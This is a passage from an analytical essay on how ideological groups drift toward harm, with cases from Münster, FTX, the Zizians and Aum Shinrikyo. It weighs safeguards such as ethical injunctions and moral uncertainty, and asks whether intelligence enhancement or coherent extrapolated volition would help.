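The second step is usually called pro-mortalism. Adding the third gives efilism, the view that the extinction of all conscious creatures is desirable. The name comes from "life" spelled backwards. Writers disagree about where the fourth step belongs. Pozzoli says pro-mortalists oppose harming others, whereas Baumgartner (2025), in *Killing for Nothing*, says pro-mortalists think creatures should die sooner "whether voluntarily or involuntarily". Bartkus used the words pro-mortalism and efilism interchangeably.

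Benatar rejects the second step. Before birth, there is nobody to miss the good things in life, but a living person has interests, and death deprives her of whatever good the future holds. He adds that death may be bad because it annihilates the person. He also warns that anyone who concludes that a life is not worth continuing should be cautious, because acting on that judgment is irreversible.

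Leak thinks Benatar's defences fail if his own description of life is right. Whether death deprives someone depends on the whole future it takes away. If a person's future would be worth −20 and a cheerful outlook added 30, the total would be +10 and death would be bad for her. But Benatar describes most lives as so poor that a cheerful outlook could rarely make up the difference. Benatar also compares annihilation to destroying a great painting that has decayed beyond repair. Destroying the painting is regrettable, but it can still be better than leaving it as it is.

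If Benatar's premises imply that death would be good for nearly everybody, that is strong evidence that he has misjudged how bad life is. Leak mentions that one philosopher has suggested rejecting antinatalism because of a similar implication. People who are glad to be alive have evidence about their own lives, and a theory that dismisses all of it as bias is somewhat like Brent Dill's theory that every kindness was secretly selfish.

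The fourth step does not follow even if Leak is right. Leak asks whether death would be good for the person who dies and recommends no action. There are many things that would be good for a person but that nobody else may force on her. Bartkus injured four people without their consent, even though he objected to birth because people do not consent to it.

### Ethical injunctions

The ethical injunctions that Brennan recommends rule out certain acts however good the argument for them. The Alignment Forum's entry *Ethical injunction* gives the example of robbing a bank to donate the money to a good cause. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky suggests that people may have evolved to believe sincerely that they should seize power for everyone's benefit, and then to use it for themselves. Someone with this bias can't detect it by asking whether her motives feel pure, so she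 should follow rules such as "do not murder even for the good of the tribe".

Some made-up numbers show why this might be sensible. Suppose murder really would be for the best in 1 of every 10,000 cases where someone considers it. Suppose also that people always recognise that case, but wrongly convince themselves in 1% of the others. Across 10,000 cases, they will be convinced about 101 times and right once, so anyone who finds herself convinced should put her chance of being right at only about 1%. She could try to correct for this bias, but she would be using the same biased judgment to do it.

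An injunction against murder might have stopped the attack on Curtis Lind in Vallejo. It might have done less in Münster, whose rulers saw beheadings as lawful punishment. They had also won control of the council legally, so a ban on cheating to gain power would not have applied at first. Menno's stricter rule banned any use of the sword, and his followers stayed peaceful. At FTX, a ban on stealing would have been enough if it clearly covered "borrowing" deposits. But injunctions work only for people who accept them before they are tempted. By Caroline Ellison's account, Sam Bankman-Fried knew the arguments for such rules and rejected them, and Ziz LaSota's circle treated rules as excuses.

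Benjamin Lay could have obeyed these injunctions and still condemned slavery as loudly as he liked. They might have ruled out his kidnapping of a child, but little would have been lost. The danger is that a group's leaders will add injunctions of their own, like the Quaker rule against unapproved publishing.

### Declining to act on arguments

The blogger Scott Alexander (2013), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, recalls a friend who complained that people lack the basic skill of believing arguments. In the version he later reposted, he says that he agreed at first, then realised hours later that it would be a terrible idea for people to have this skill. He thinks he could out-argue most uneducated people on many subjects, whether or not he was right, and that they would be sensible to withhold belief even if they couldn't find the mistake in his argument. He calls this attitude epistemic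 learned helplessness.

If a person is bad at spotting errors, her failure to refute an argument is barely evidence that it is sound. Suppose only 5% of the arguments she hears for shocking conclusions are sound, and she fails to refute 95% of the sound ones and 80% of the unsound ones. An argument she can't refute then has only about a 6% chance of being sound.

This attitude could have kept many people out of trouble. A citizen of Münster who couldn't answer Bernhard Rothmann's arguments on infant baptism could have stayed a Lutheran. Ellison could have told Bankman-Fried that she couldn't refute his views on risk but would not touch customers' money. A reader of LaSota's blog could have found her decision theory clever and still kept paying rent. The attitude would have restrained Rothmann, Bankman-Fried and LaSota less, because they were confident in their own reasoning.

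Lay's listeners, however, could have used the same attitude to ignore him. Slaveholding Friends had no good reply to his argument that buying captives paid for wars, but they could have said that clever arguments often mislead people and kept their slaves. Similarly, the meetings that considered the Germantown petition found it too weighty to judge. Declining to act on an argument is safest when inaction hurts nobody, but slaveholders who changed nothing went on hurting people.

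### Spreading confidence over several theories

Someone unsure which moral theory is true can divide her confidence between several. Under one method, she scores an act by each theory and weights the scores by how likely she thinks the theories are. Suppose she is 80% confident in consequentialism and 20% confident in a theory that forbids killing. Killing one person to save five scores +4 on the first and −100 on the second. The total is

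0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 100 = −16.8,

so she shouldn't do it, even though the theory she thinks more likely recommends it.

This method would have supported Lay. Suppose a slaveholder thought there was only a 10% chance that slavery was a great wrong, worth −100, and a 90% chance that it was acceptable and worth +5 to him. Keeping slaves would score 4.5 − 10, or −5.5. By this method, he should have freed them even though he thought Lay was probably mistaken.

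Any theory with large enough stakes can dominate the calculation. If a theory has a 1% chance of being true, and an act is worth a million if it is, the theory adds 10,000 to the act's expected value. For a Münster preacher, the fate of eternal souls could outweigh almost any ordinary scruple, as could billions of farm animals for a Zizian or the far future for a donor. This is much the same problem as fanaticism in decision theory, which made it hard to say when to stop taking Bankman-Fried's doubling bet.

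There is also no agreed way to compare the theories' scores. The −100 for killing was arbitrary, and with −10 the total would have been +1.2, in favour of the killing. If a theory forbids something absolutely and she scores that as minus infinity, even a tiny chance that the theory is right outweighs every other consideration. She might refuse a blood transfusion because some religion might be right to forbid it. Some philosophers prefer to imagine a parliament in which delegates for each theory bargain, so that a theory can't win just by assigning the highest stakes. That would restrain fanatical theories better, but someone still has to decide how many seats each theory gets, and Bankman-Fried could have given nearly all of them to utilitarianism.

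### Discounting long chains

If an argument has ten independent steps, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With five steps, it is 59%. People easily miss this because they consider the steps one at a time, find each convincing, and don't lower their confidence as the steps add up.

The 35% figure assumes that the ten steps are independent. The chance that all ten hold could be as high as 90% if the steps tend to be true or false together, or close to zero if their errors rarely coincide. The conclusion might also be true for some other reason when the argument fails, so the probability that the argument works is only a minimum for the probability that the conclusion is true.

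Brennan recommends trusting a chain of reasoning less the longer and more abstract it is, especially if it concludes that hurting people is acceptable or that one thing matters so much that nothing else does. The advice about conclusions is more useful than the advice about length and abstraction. The arguments attributed to Bankman-Fried and the Zizians each had about five steps. If each step had a 90% chance of being right, the whole argument would still be more likely right than wrong, but a 41% chance of error is far too high for anyone who plans to kill somebody.

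An argument's length also depends on how someone writes it down, and short arguments can be terrible. "We can borrow the deposits and put them back later" takes hardly any reasoning, and Rothmann's case for polygamy had only two main steps. The rule would at least have favored Lay's argument about paying for war, which was just as short.

### Asking outsiders first

Another possible rule would let people believe anything and make any personal sacrifice, but require them to get agreement from outside the group before harming anyone. Münster's rulers would have needed approval for the expulsions from someone other than their own followers. FTX would have had to ask its customers, who would have refused. Whoever attacked Lind would have needed agreement from people with no stake in the dispute over his property, and it is hard to imagine anyone giving it.

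Under this rule, Lay could have preached as much as he wanted. The Quakers could also have freed their own slaves without anyone's permission, because they were ending a harm they were doing themselves. Many of the conclusions that later generations accepted were also about ending one's own harmful practices, so the rule is less conservative than it first appears.

Requiring approval from the outside society fails when that society is the wrongdoer. Slaves who meant to fight for their freedom, a right the Germantown petitioners had raised, would have needed approval from a society that bought and sold them. The Anabaptists of Münster would have needed it from a bishop who had ordered their imprisonment and was very unlikely to let them defend themselves.

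An exception for wicked societies would also cover the dangerous groups, since most of them thought they lived in one. A narrower exception might count the alleged victims among the people whose agreement matters. Lay's neighbours could have asked the slaves in their own fields whether they wanted anyone to fight on their behalf. LaSota's circle could not ask animals that question, and Bartkus could not ask people who had never been born.

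## Whether more intelligent reasoners drift less

Rules such as "do not murder, however good the argument" work by making people trust their own reasoning less. Another remedy would be to improve the reasoning. If groups drift because their members miss the flaws in bad arguments, more intelligent members should miss fewer of them. Some people also expect much wiser humans to agree about values, and they propose cognitive enhancement to raise human intelligence above its present range, partly so that such people can handle advanced AI.

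Nobody has greatly enhanced a human being's intelligence, so all the evidence is indirect. It comes from differences in intelligence among ordinary people, from professional philosophers, and from groups with unusually able members. On the whole, it suggests that more intelligent people get more questions right but favor their own side about as much as anyone else does.

### What we would want if we knew more

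Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, asked what goal a programmer should give a superintelligent AI. He distrusted any fixed list of moral principles, because the programmers might choose the wrong ones and be unable to undo the choice. He proposed that the AI work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. He called these wishes our coherent extrapolated volition.

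Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so if Fred knew more he would ask for box B. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI can detect that Fred simply hates Steve, that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that with less hatred he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's extrapolated volition does not include killing Steve.

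The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. A strong, settled wish of 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused wish of 60%, so this would not be a majority vote. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI should stop rather than guess. Yudkowsky therefore did not assume that wiser people would agree about everything, but his plan achieves little unless they agree about a lot.

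Yudkowsky wrote that people should not override a friend who has heard their argument and still disagrees, because people are bad at guessing what others would want and too eager to interfere. Mori Tsuneo did what this rule forbids when he beat his comrades for the sake of the communists he believed they would become.

He had doubts about the proposal too. He wrote that extrapolation would seek out the light in human nature, then added, "I think. I'm not sure about this part." Much depends on whether thinking faster would help someone like Fred, who already has an excuse for killing Steve, to see through that excuse or to find a better one.

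### The case for enhancement

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former doctoral student at Berkeley, founded the Berkeley Genomics Project in late 2024 to advocate editing the genes of human embryos. According to Mother Jones (2026), he hopes that some of the resulting people will understand advanced AI well enough to keep its goals compatible with human survival. The magazine adds that the idea appeals to some of the billionaires who paid for the AI boom.

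Benson-Tilsen sets out his reasons in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), where HIA stands for human intelligence amplification. His shortest argument goes like this:

1. Making people less intelligent would not lower the risk that AI destroys humanity.
2. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the best one.
3. So making people more intelligent would probably lower the risk.

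He says this isn't a proof, and the first step is doubtful. People not clever enough to build advanced AI would be in no danger from it, though they might be less able to deal with other dangers.

He also answers the objection that the world needs better values more than it needs cleverness. He says that judgment and wisdom are difficult mental tasks and that "even values depend on understanding", so intelligence should help with them too. The Quakers give this some support, since Benjamin Lay's argument that buying slaves paid for wars could only persuade people who understood how traders obtained their captives.

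Benson-Tilsen concedes that very smart people can deceive themselves, but thinks self-deception is harder about things that are concrete and near. Hardly anyone jumps off a roof believing he can fly. Understanding can also make an abstract danger feel concrete, which is why people who know how HIV spreads recoil from a used needle. The United Red Army's purge in Japan is a problem for this argument. Several members were nurses, who understood better than most people what beatings, hunger and cold do to a body, and none of them stopped it.

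His reply to critics who say enhancement would increase the danger is weaker. He suspects they are not quite sincere, because if they believed society used cleverness for bad ends, they would be working to fix that. But the objection could be correct even if he is right about their motives. He does invite counterarguments, and says he might talk himself out of the work.

The most common objection is that an embryo edited this year would need about twenty years to grow up, and many people expect AI to surpass humans sooner. *New cause area*, a forum post in favour of enhancement, replies that nobody should be very confident that AI will do so that soon. It adds that even if governments managed to delay AI, humanity would eventually need a way out, and it would be better to have one in forty years than in fifty. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the enhanced people would use their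 abilities well.

### Intelligence and one-sided reasoning

Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence in a way that favours one's own opinions. Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed research on it in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013) and concluded that the size of the bias has very little to do with intelligence.

In one experiment, American students read about a German car that was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in other vehicles. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Other students read that the car was a Ford Explorer and that Germany was considering a ban, and only 51% thought Germany should go ahead. Both versions used the Explorer's real figures. Students above the median in intelligence showed this bias as much as those below it. In other work, the same researchers found myside bias on fifteen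 policy questions, and it was no smaller in the more able group on any of them.

Earlier studies by David Perkins suggest why. When he asked people to list arguments about an issue, the more intelligent ones produced more arguments overall, but intelligence was much less related to how many they produced against their own position. Bernhard Rothmann was good at producing arguments for his own side and could find scriptural support for whatever the Münster Anabaptists had just done.

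More intelligent people are better at recognizing a valid argument with a false conclusion when they are told to ignore what they already believe. For example, if everything people smoke is healthy and people smoke cigarettes, it follows that cigarettes are healthy, although this is false. More intelligent people can reason against their own beliefs but don't unless something prompts them to. Most of these studies tested university students, so they provide little evidence about people of low intelligence and none about people far above the present range.

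People also tend to think they are less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich found that this tendency was, if anything, stronger in people who scored higher on measures of thinking ability. Those people were mostly no less biased when tested.

Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, repeated the test with 653 people and then another 404. They measured ability directly, whereas West's team had relied on test scores that students reported from memory. The correlation between ability and the blind spot was 0.20 in both samples, so one accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other.

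In the second experiment, more able people were less prone to three of the six biases. For instance, an irrelevant number was less likely to sway their estimates. They were no less prone to the other three, which included giving themselves too much credit. Mandel and colleagues also doubt that the blind spot is a true error. Researchers usually begin by telling participants that people in general have the bias, so participants may rate others as biased because they have just been told so. The blind spot is therefore weak evidence that clever people are especially deluded about themselves. But it is still worrying, for a group that relies on its members to notice their own bias, that more able people were no less prone to giving themselves too much credit.

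### Numeracy and politics

A better-known experiment suggested that ability makes partisanship worse. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented study. For some people the study was about a skin cream, and for others it was about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example of the gun-control version:

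| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share of cities where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Crime rose in 223 of the cities that had gun control and 107 of those that didn't. These figures favour gun control, because the first group was much larger and crime rose in a smaller share of it. At a glance, though, the higher count makes gun control look harmful, and comparing proportions is hard enough that many people don't try.

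When the data were about skin cream, people who were good with numbers did much better than the rest. When the data were about gun control, they did better only if the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate people were the most divided. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their ability selectively. A person loses nothing by misreading data about gun control, but she may lose her friends' trust if she disagrees with them. In a high-demand group, where her friends may also be her employers and housemates, she would have even more to lose.

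Later studies have mostly failed to reproduce this result. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count six failures, three mixed results and one independent success, in Australia. In one of the failures, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 people read tables about subjects such as masks, vaccines and lockdowns. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well whichever answer was right.

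Stagnaro and colleagues then ran the largest test, after one of the original researchers had agreed that their sample would be representative enough. They gave 2,355 Americans tables on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. People were about nine percentage points more likely to get the answer right if it suited their politics. More numerate people did better whether or not the right answer suited their politics, and by almost exactly the same amount. On gun control, the bias appeared only among the less numerate, the reverse of the original finding, though this difference might be due to chance.

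This supports the case for enhancement, since it suggests that greater ability generally brings people closer to the truth, even on divisive subjects. But the nine-point bias did not shrink as numeracy rose, which fits what Stanovich, West and Toplak found. Together, the two results suggest that more intelligent people would make fewer mistakes overall, but that their remaining mistakes would still favour their own side. The tables also had right answers that anyone could work out, which a group deciding whether loyalty to a spouse is selfish would not have.

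### People who argue about morality for a living

Moral philosophers are perhaps the nearest thing to enhanced moral reasoners, since they have spent years practising. In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman asked moral philosophers, other academics and members of the public about moral dilemmas, including one about pushing a man to his death to save five others. People's verdicts depended partly on which case they read first, and the order affected philosophers as much as everyone else.

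The order of the cases also influenced whether the philosophers later endorsed general principles such as the doctrine of double effect, which says that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. Their training may have helped them find principles that fitted the judgments they had just made. In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case. This didn't reduce the effect of order, even among philosophers who called themselves experts on the problem.

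These were quick answers to invented cases, and philosophers would presumably take more care over a real life-or-death decision. Schwitzgebel and another philosopher, Joshua Rust, surveyed ethicists and other professors in five American states about their own conduct, including voting, replying to students' emails, giving to charity and phoning their mothers, and checked some of the answers against records. Ethicists behaved no better overall than the other professors.

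The gap between ethicists' views and their behavior was clearest on meat. About 60% of the ethicists said it was wrong to eat mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten a mammal at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of the other professors, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison can't show how studying ethics affects behavior, because people who take it up might otherwise have behaved worse than average. A later survey of 417 professors in German-speaking countries also found that ethicists behaved no better on most questions, though they did report eating less meat.

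An experiment with students gives more direct evidence that moral arguments can change conduct. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer had some students in large philosophy classes discuss the ethics of eating meat while others discussed charity. Afterwards, the share of meals bought on campus that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and stayed at 52% in the second.

The ethicists' failure to act on their conclusions is partly reassuring about drift. Someone who believes meat is murder and still eats hamburgers is inconsistent, but he is unlikely to attack a butcher. The groups that did the most harm were full of people who acted on their conclusions. If enhancement made people better at following arguments and more consistent in acting on them, it would remove this accidental safeguard.

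### Engineers and extremists

The sociologists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog studied the education of violent extremists in *Engineers of Jihad* (2016). About 45% of the Islamist militants from the Muslim world whose degree subject they could establish had studied engineering, several times the share they would have expected from the number of engineers among graduates. They also found many engineers on the violent far right but very few on the violent far left, whose members had more often studied the humanities and social sciences.

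They think poor job prospects explain part of the pattern, because many of these graduates came from countries with little work for them. They also suggest that engineering attracts more people who dislike ambiguity, and that such people prefer ideologies with clear answers and a firm social order. Both explanations are uncertain, and almost no engineers become terrorists. But the figures count against the idea that a demanding technical education protects people from extreme doctrines. The figures also suggest that temperament influences which doctrine attracts a person, and higher intelligence might not change that.

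### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo shows how able people can put their skills to use in service of a bad premise. Asahara Shōkō, a former acupuncturist, started it as a yoga class in 1984. By the early 1990s it had thousands of members, including graduates of Japan's best universities. Tsuchiya Masami, an organic chemist, worked out how to make nerve gas, and Endō Seiichi, who had studied virology, worked on biological weapons.

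Asahara justified killing with the doctrine of *poa*. The word comes from a Tibetan Buddhist practice of guiding a person's consciousness to a better rebirth at death. His version went roughly like this:

1. What people do in this life determines their next one.
2. Someone who lives badly makes his next life worse every day.
3. An enlightened guru can send a dying person to a higher rebirth.
4. So if the guru has such a person killed, the victim benefits.

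The argument depends mostly on the third step, which no living person could check. Asahara, like Mori in his theory of beatings, presented violence as help for the victim. His argument was even harder to refute because people could see that Mori's victims had failed to become better communists, but nobody could see where Asahara's victims had supposedly gone.

In 1989 members killed a follower who wanted to leave, and then a lawyer who was acting against the group, along with his wife and baby son. In June 1994 they released sarin, a nerve gas, in Matsumoto, killing eight people. On 20 March 1995, when the group expected a police raid, five members punctured bags of sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least thirteen people and injuring thousands. The state hanged Asahara and twelve of his followers in 2018.

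The five attackers included Hayashi Ikuo, a heart surgeon, and Toyoda Tōru, who had been a doctoral student in physics at the University of Tokyo. Hayashi later told the court that he had looked at a woman near him in the carriage and realised she would die unless she got off. He punctured the bag anyway. He knew from his medical training what the sarin would do, but that training couldn't help him judge whether Asahara was right about rebirth.

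The scientists' skills made the group more dangerous without making its doctrine any more accurate. Tsuchiya could test whether he had made sarin, and correct his method if he hadn't, but he couldn't use chemistry to test the doctrine of *poa*. The group's abilities were also uneven, and it would probably have killed many more people if its scientists had been better. Its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin failed, and the sarin it used in Tokyo was impure because members had made it in a hurry.

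Aum is only one case, and a notorious one. The scientists who joined it had chosen to follow a guru, so they may have differed from other scientists in ways that mattered more than their intelligence.

### What extra intelligence might change

More intelligent members might protect a group from drift because they would spot more errors, as the numeracy studies suggest, and think of more alternatives. In Münster, for example, someone who accepted the Bible's authority might have come up with Menno Simons's reading of it as well as Rothmann's. More intelligent members would also depend less on a leader, such as Mori, to tell them what their premises imply.

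The same abilities could do harm. People who are better at finding arguments can find better excuses. They can also learn faster how to make weapons or move money. The first people to seek enhancement for their children might already be committed to an unusual cause, as Noyes's volunteers were when they joined his breeding programme at Oneida.

A very intelligent person may also have few people around her who can check her reasoning. Suppose a leader and five listeners each have a 30% chance of noticing a serious flaw in his argument. The chance that all six miss it is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Now suppose the leader is much cleverer. He has a 60% chance of catching his own mistakes, but those that remain are so subtle that each listener has only a 5% chance of noticing them. The chance that everybody misses the flaw is

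0.4 × 0.95⁵ = 0.31,

so the group is worse off for having a cleverer leader. If all six were as clever as he is, with a 60% chance each, the flaw would survive only about 0.4% of the time.

Benson-Tilsen makes a related point for enhancement. He suspects that very bright children with too few peers grow up drawn to powerful projects they can carry out without anyone's permission, and that having many such children together would make them more inclined to cooperate. He also wants enhancement to be widely available, because if only a minority had it, they might escape everyone else's control or their morals might start to deviate.

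The calculation supports him, but it assumes that the six people look for flaws independently. If they all want the conclusion to be true, they will tend to overlook the same flaws, and the research on myside bias gives no reason to think that cleverness would prevent this. People who disagreed with the leader from the start would be more useful than additional brilliant friends.

### One group in a hundred

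Even if enhancement made each group safer, the world might not become safer. In a 2016 paper, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several well-meaning people could each do something that affects everyone, such as publishing the recipe for a dangerous virus, and each judges separately whether it would do more good than harm. Only one of them has to act, so the most optimistic person in effect makes the decision, and that person's estimate of the benefit is likely to be too high.

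Suppose 100 independent groups each have a 1% chance of reaching a disastrous conclusion and acting on it. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If enhancement halves each group's chance of error, to 0.5%, the chance of at least one disaster falls to 39%. But if it also doubles the number of groups with the power to cause one, the chance goes back up to 63%. To get the overall risk for 100 groups down to 1%, each group's chance of error would have to be about 0.01%.

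The groups may not be independent. If they all read the same books and make the same mistakes, the chance that at least one goes wrong could be as low as 1%, but if one did, all hundred would.

Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that people in this position should talk to one another first, or act only if most of the others agree. Following that advice would clearly have helped in the sarin case. Most leading Quakers disagreed with Lay, so it would have been a bad rule for him if it had stopped him from speaking. The unilateralist's curse applies best to acts that one group can carry out alone and nobody can undo. Lay could only try to persuade people, and they were free to refuse, as they did for years.

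### Better minds or better characters

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008, and at greater length in *Unfit for the Future* (2012), that making people more intelligent without making them more moral could be disastrous. They say it is much easier to harm people than to benefit them to the same degree. One person can kill many others in a minute, but hardly anyone gets the chance to save as many. As knowledge grows, more people will be able to cause enormous harm, and even a few who want to would be enough. Human morality evolved in small groups and still makes people care mostly about those close to them. Persson and Savulescu therefore want research on moral enhancement, possibly with drugs or genetic changes that strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

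Benson-Tilsen agrees that it is easier to hurt than to help, but he reaches the opposite conclusion. He gives the example of surgery, where anyone can cut a patient open but only someone with a great deal of knowledge can cure her. Because good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones, he thinks extra brainpower will help people trying to do good more than people trying to do harm. His argument is about what most people would achieve with more ability, while theirs is about what the worst few would do. If a single disaster could end everything, theirs matters more, because no later benefits would make up for it.

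The bioethicist John Harris objects that people become more moral mainly by reasoning, so education and cognitive enhancement already bring about much of this improvement. He also worries that changing people's emotions directly would take away their freedom to do wrong, and with it much of the value of doing right. The students who bought less meat give some support to his first point, but what the ethicists ate for dinner is evidence against it.

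Another problem with moral enhancement is deciding which traits to strengthen. Members of the United Red Army might have stopped the beatings if they had felt more sympathy for the person tied to the post. But the Zizians were driven partly by concern for animal suffering, and Sam Bankman-Fried, if he was sincere, by concern for strangers. Stronger altruism would make such people more committed to whatever they believed would help. Whoever chose the traits might also, like Noyes, belong to a group that had already drifted.

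Beren Millidge argues that enhanced humans would be harder to keep to good values than AI would. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* quotes his view that people who disagree are assuming that humans have some "intrinsic and ineffable access" to human values. An advocate of enhancement can reply, without assuming any such access, that enhanced children would have human emotions and grow up in human families, whereas an AI might have neither. That is a real advantage, but Mori and Asahara had it too, and it did not keep them to good values.

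### Would reflection converge?

Yudkowsky's proposal works best if wiser people would want similar things. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill think it is unlikely that most people, given time to reflect, would arrive at the right moral view and be moved to act on it.

Even if there are moral truths, people might not converge, because they might decline to reflect, or might discover the truth and not care about it. If there are none, people who start with different values and reflect in different ways have no particular reason to reach the same conclusions. Present agreement may also be misleading. A person who values pleasure above all and a person who values wild nature both want hospitals, peace and enough to eat, but if each controlled a whole planet, the first might fill it with happy minds and the second might leave it untouched.

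The philosopher Derek Parfit was more hopeful. He thought much moral disagreement comes from mistakes and distorting influences, and that under ideal conditions nearly everyone would reach similar enough moral beliefs. The end of legal slavery is the best historical evidence for this, but argument was not its only cause, and one success doesn't show that other disputes will end the same way. Professional philosophers have had more time to reflect than most people, but in a large 2020 survey they were divided fairly evenly among consequentialism, rule-based ethics and virtue ethics.

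Moorhouse and MacAskill think compromise might achieve some of what convergence can't. People with different values can often trade. For example, someone who wants happy minds could get one planet and a nature lover could get another. This works only if nobody can gain by threatening to do what the others most hate. The Zizians' decision theory was meant to handle threats of this kind.

Yudkowsky's original plan allows for some disagreement, because the AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed and would leave the other choices open. No one knows how much it could then do. Even agreement among enhanced people would need careful checking. If a few clinics had selected them for the same traits, and they had gone to the same schools and read the same books, agreement among a hundred of them might be little better evidence than one person's opinion.
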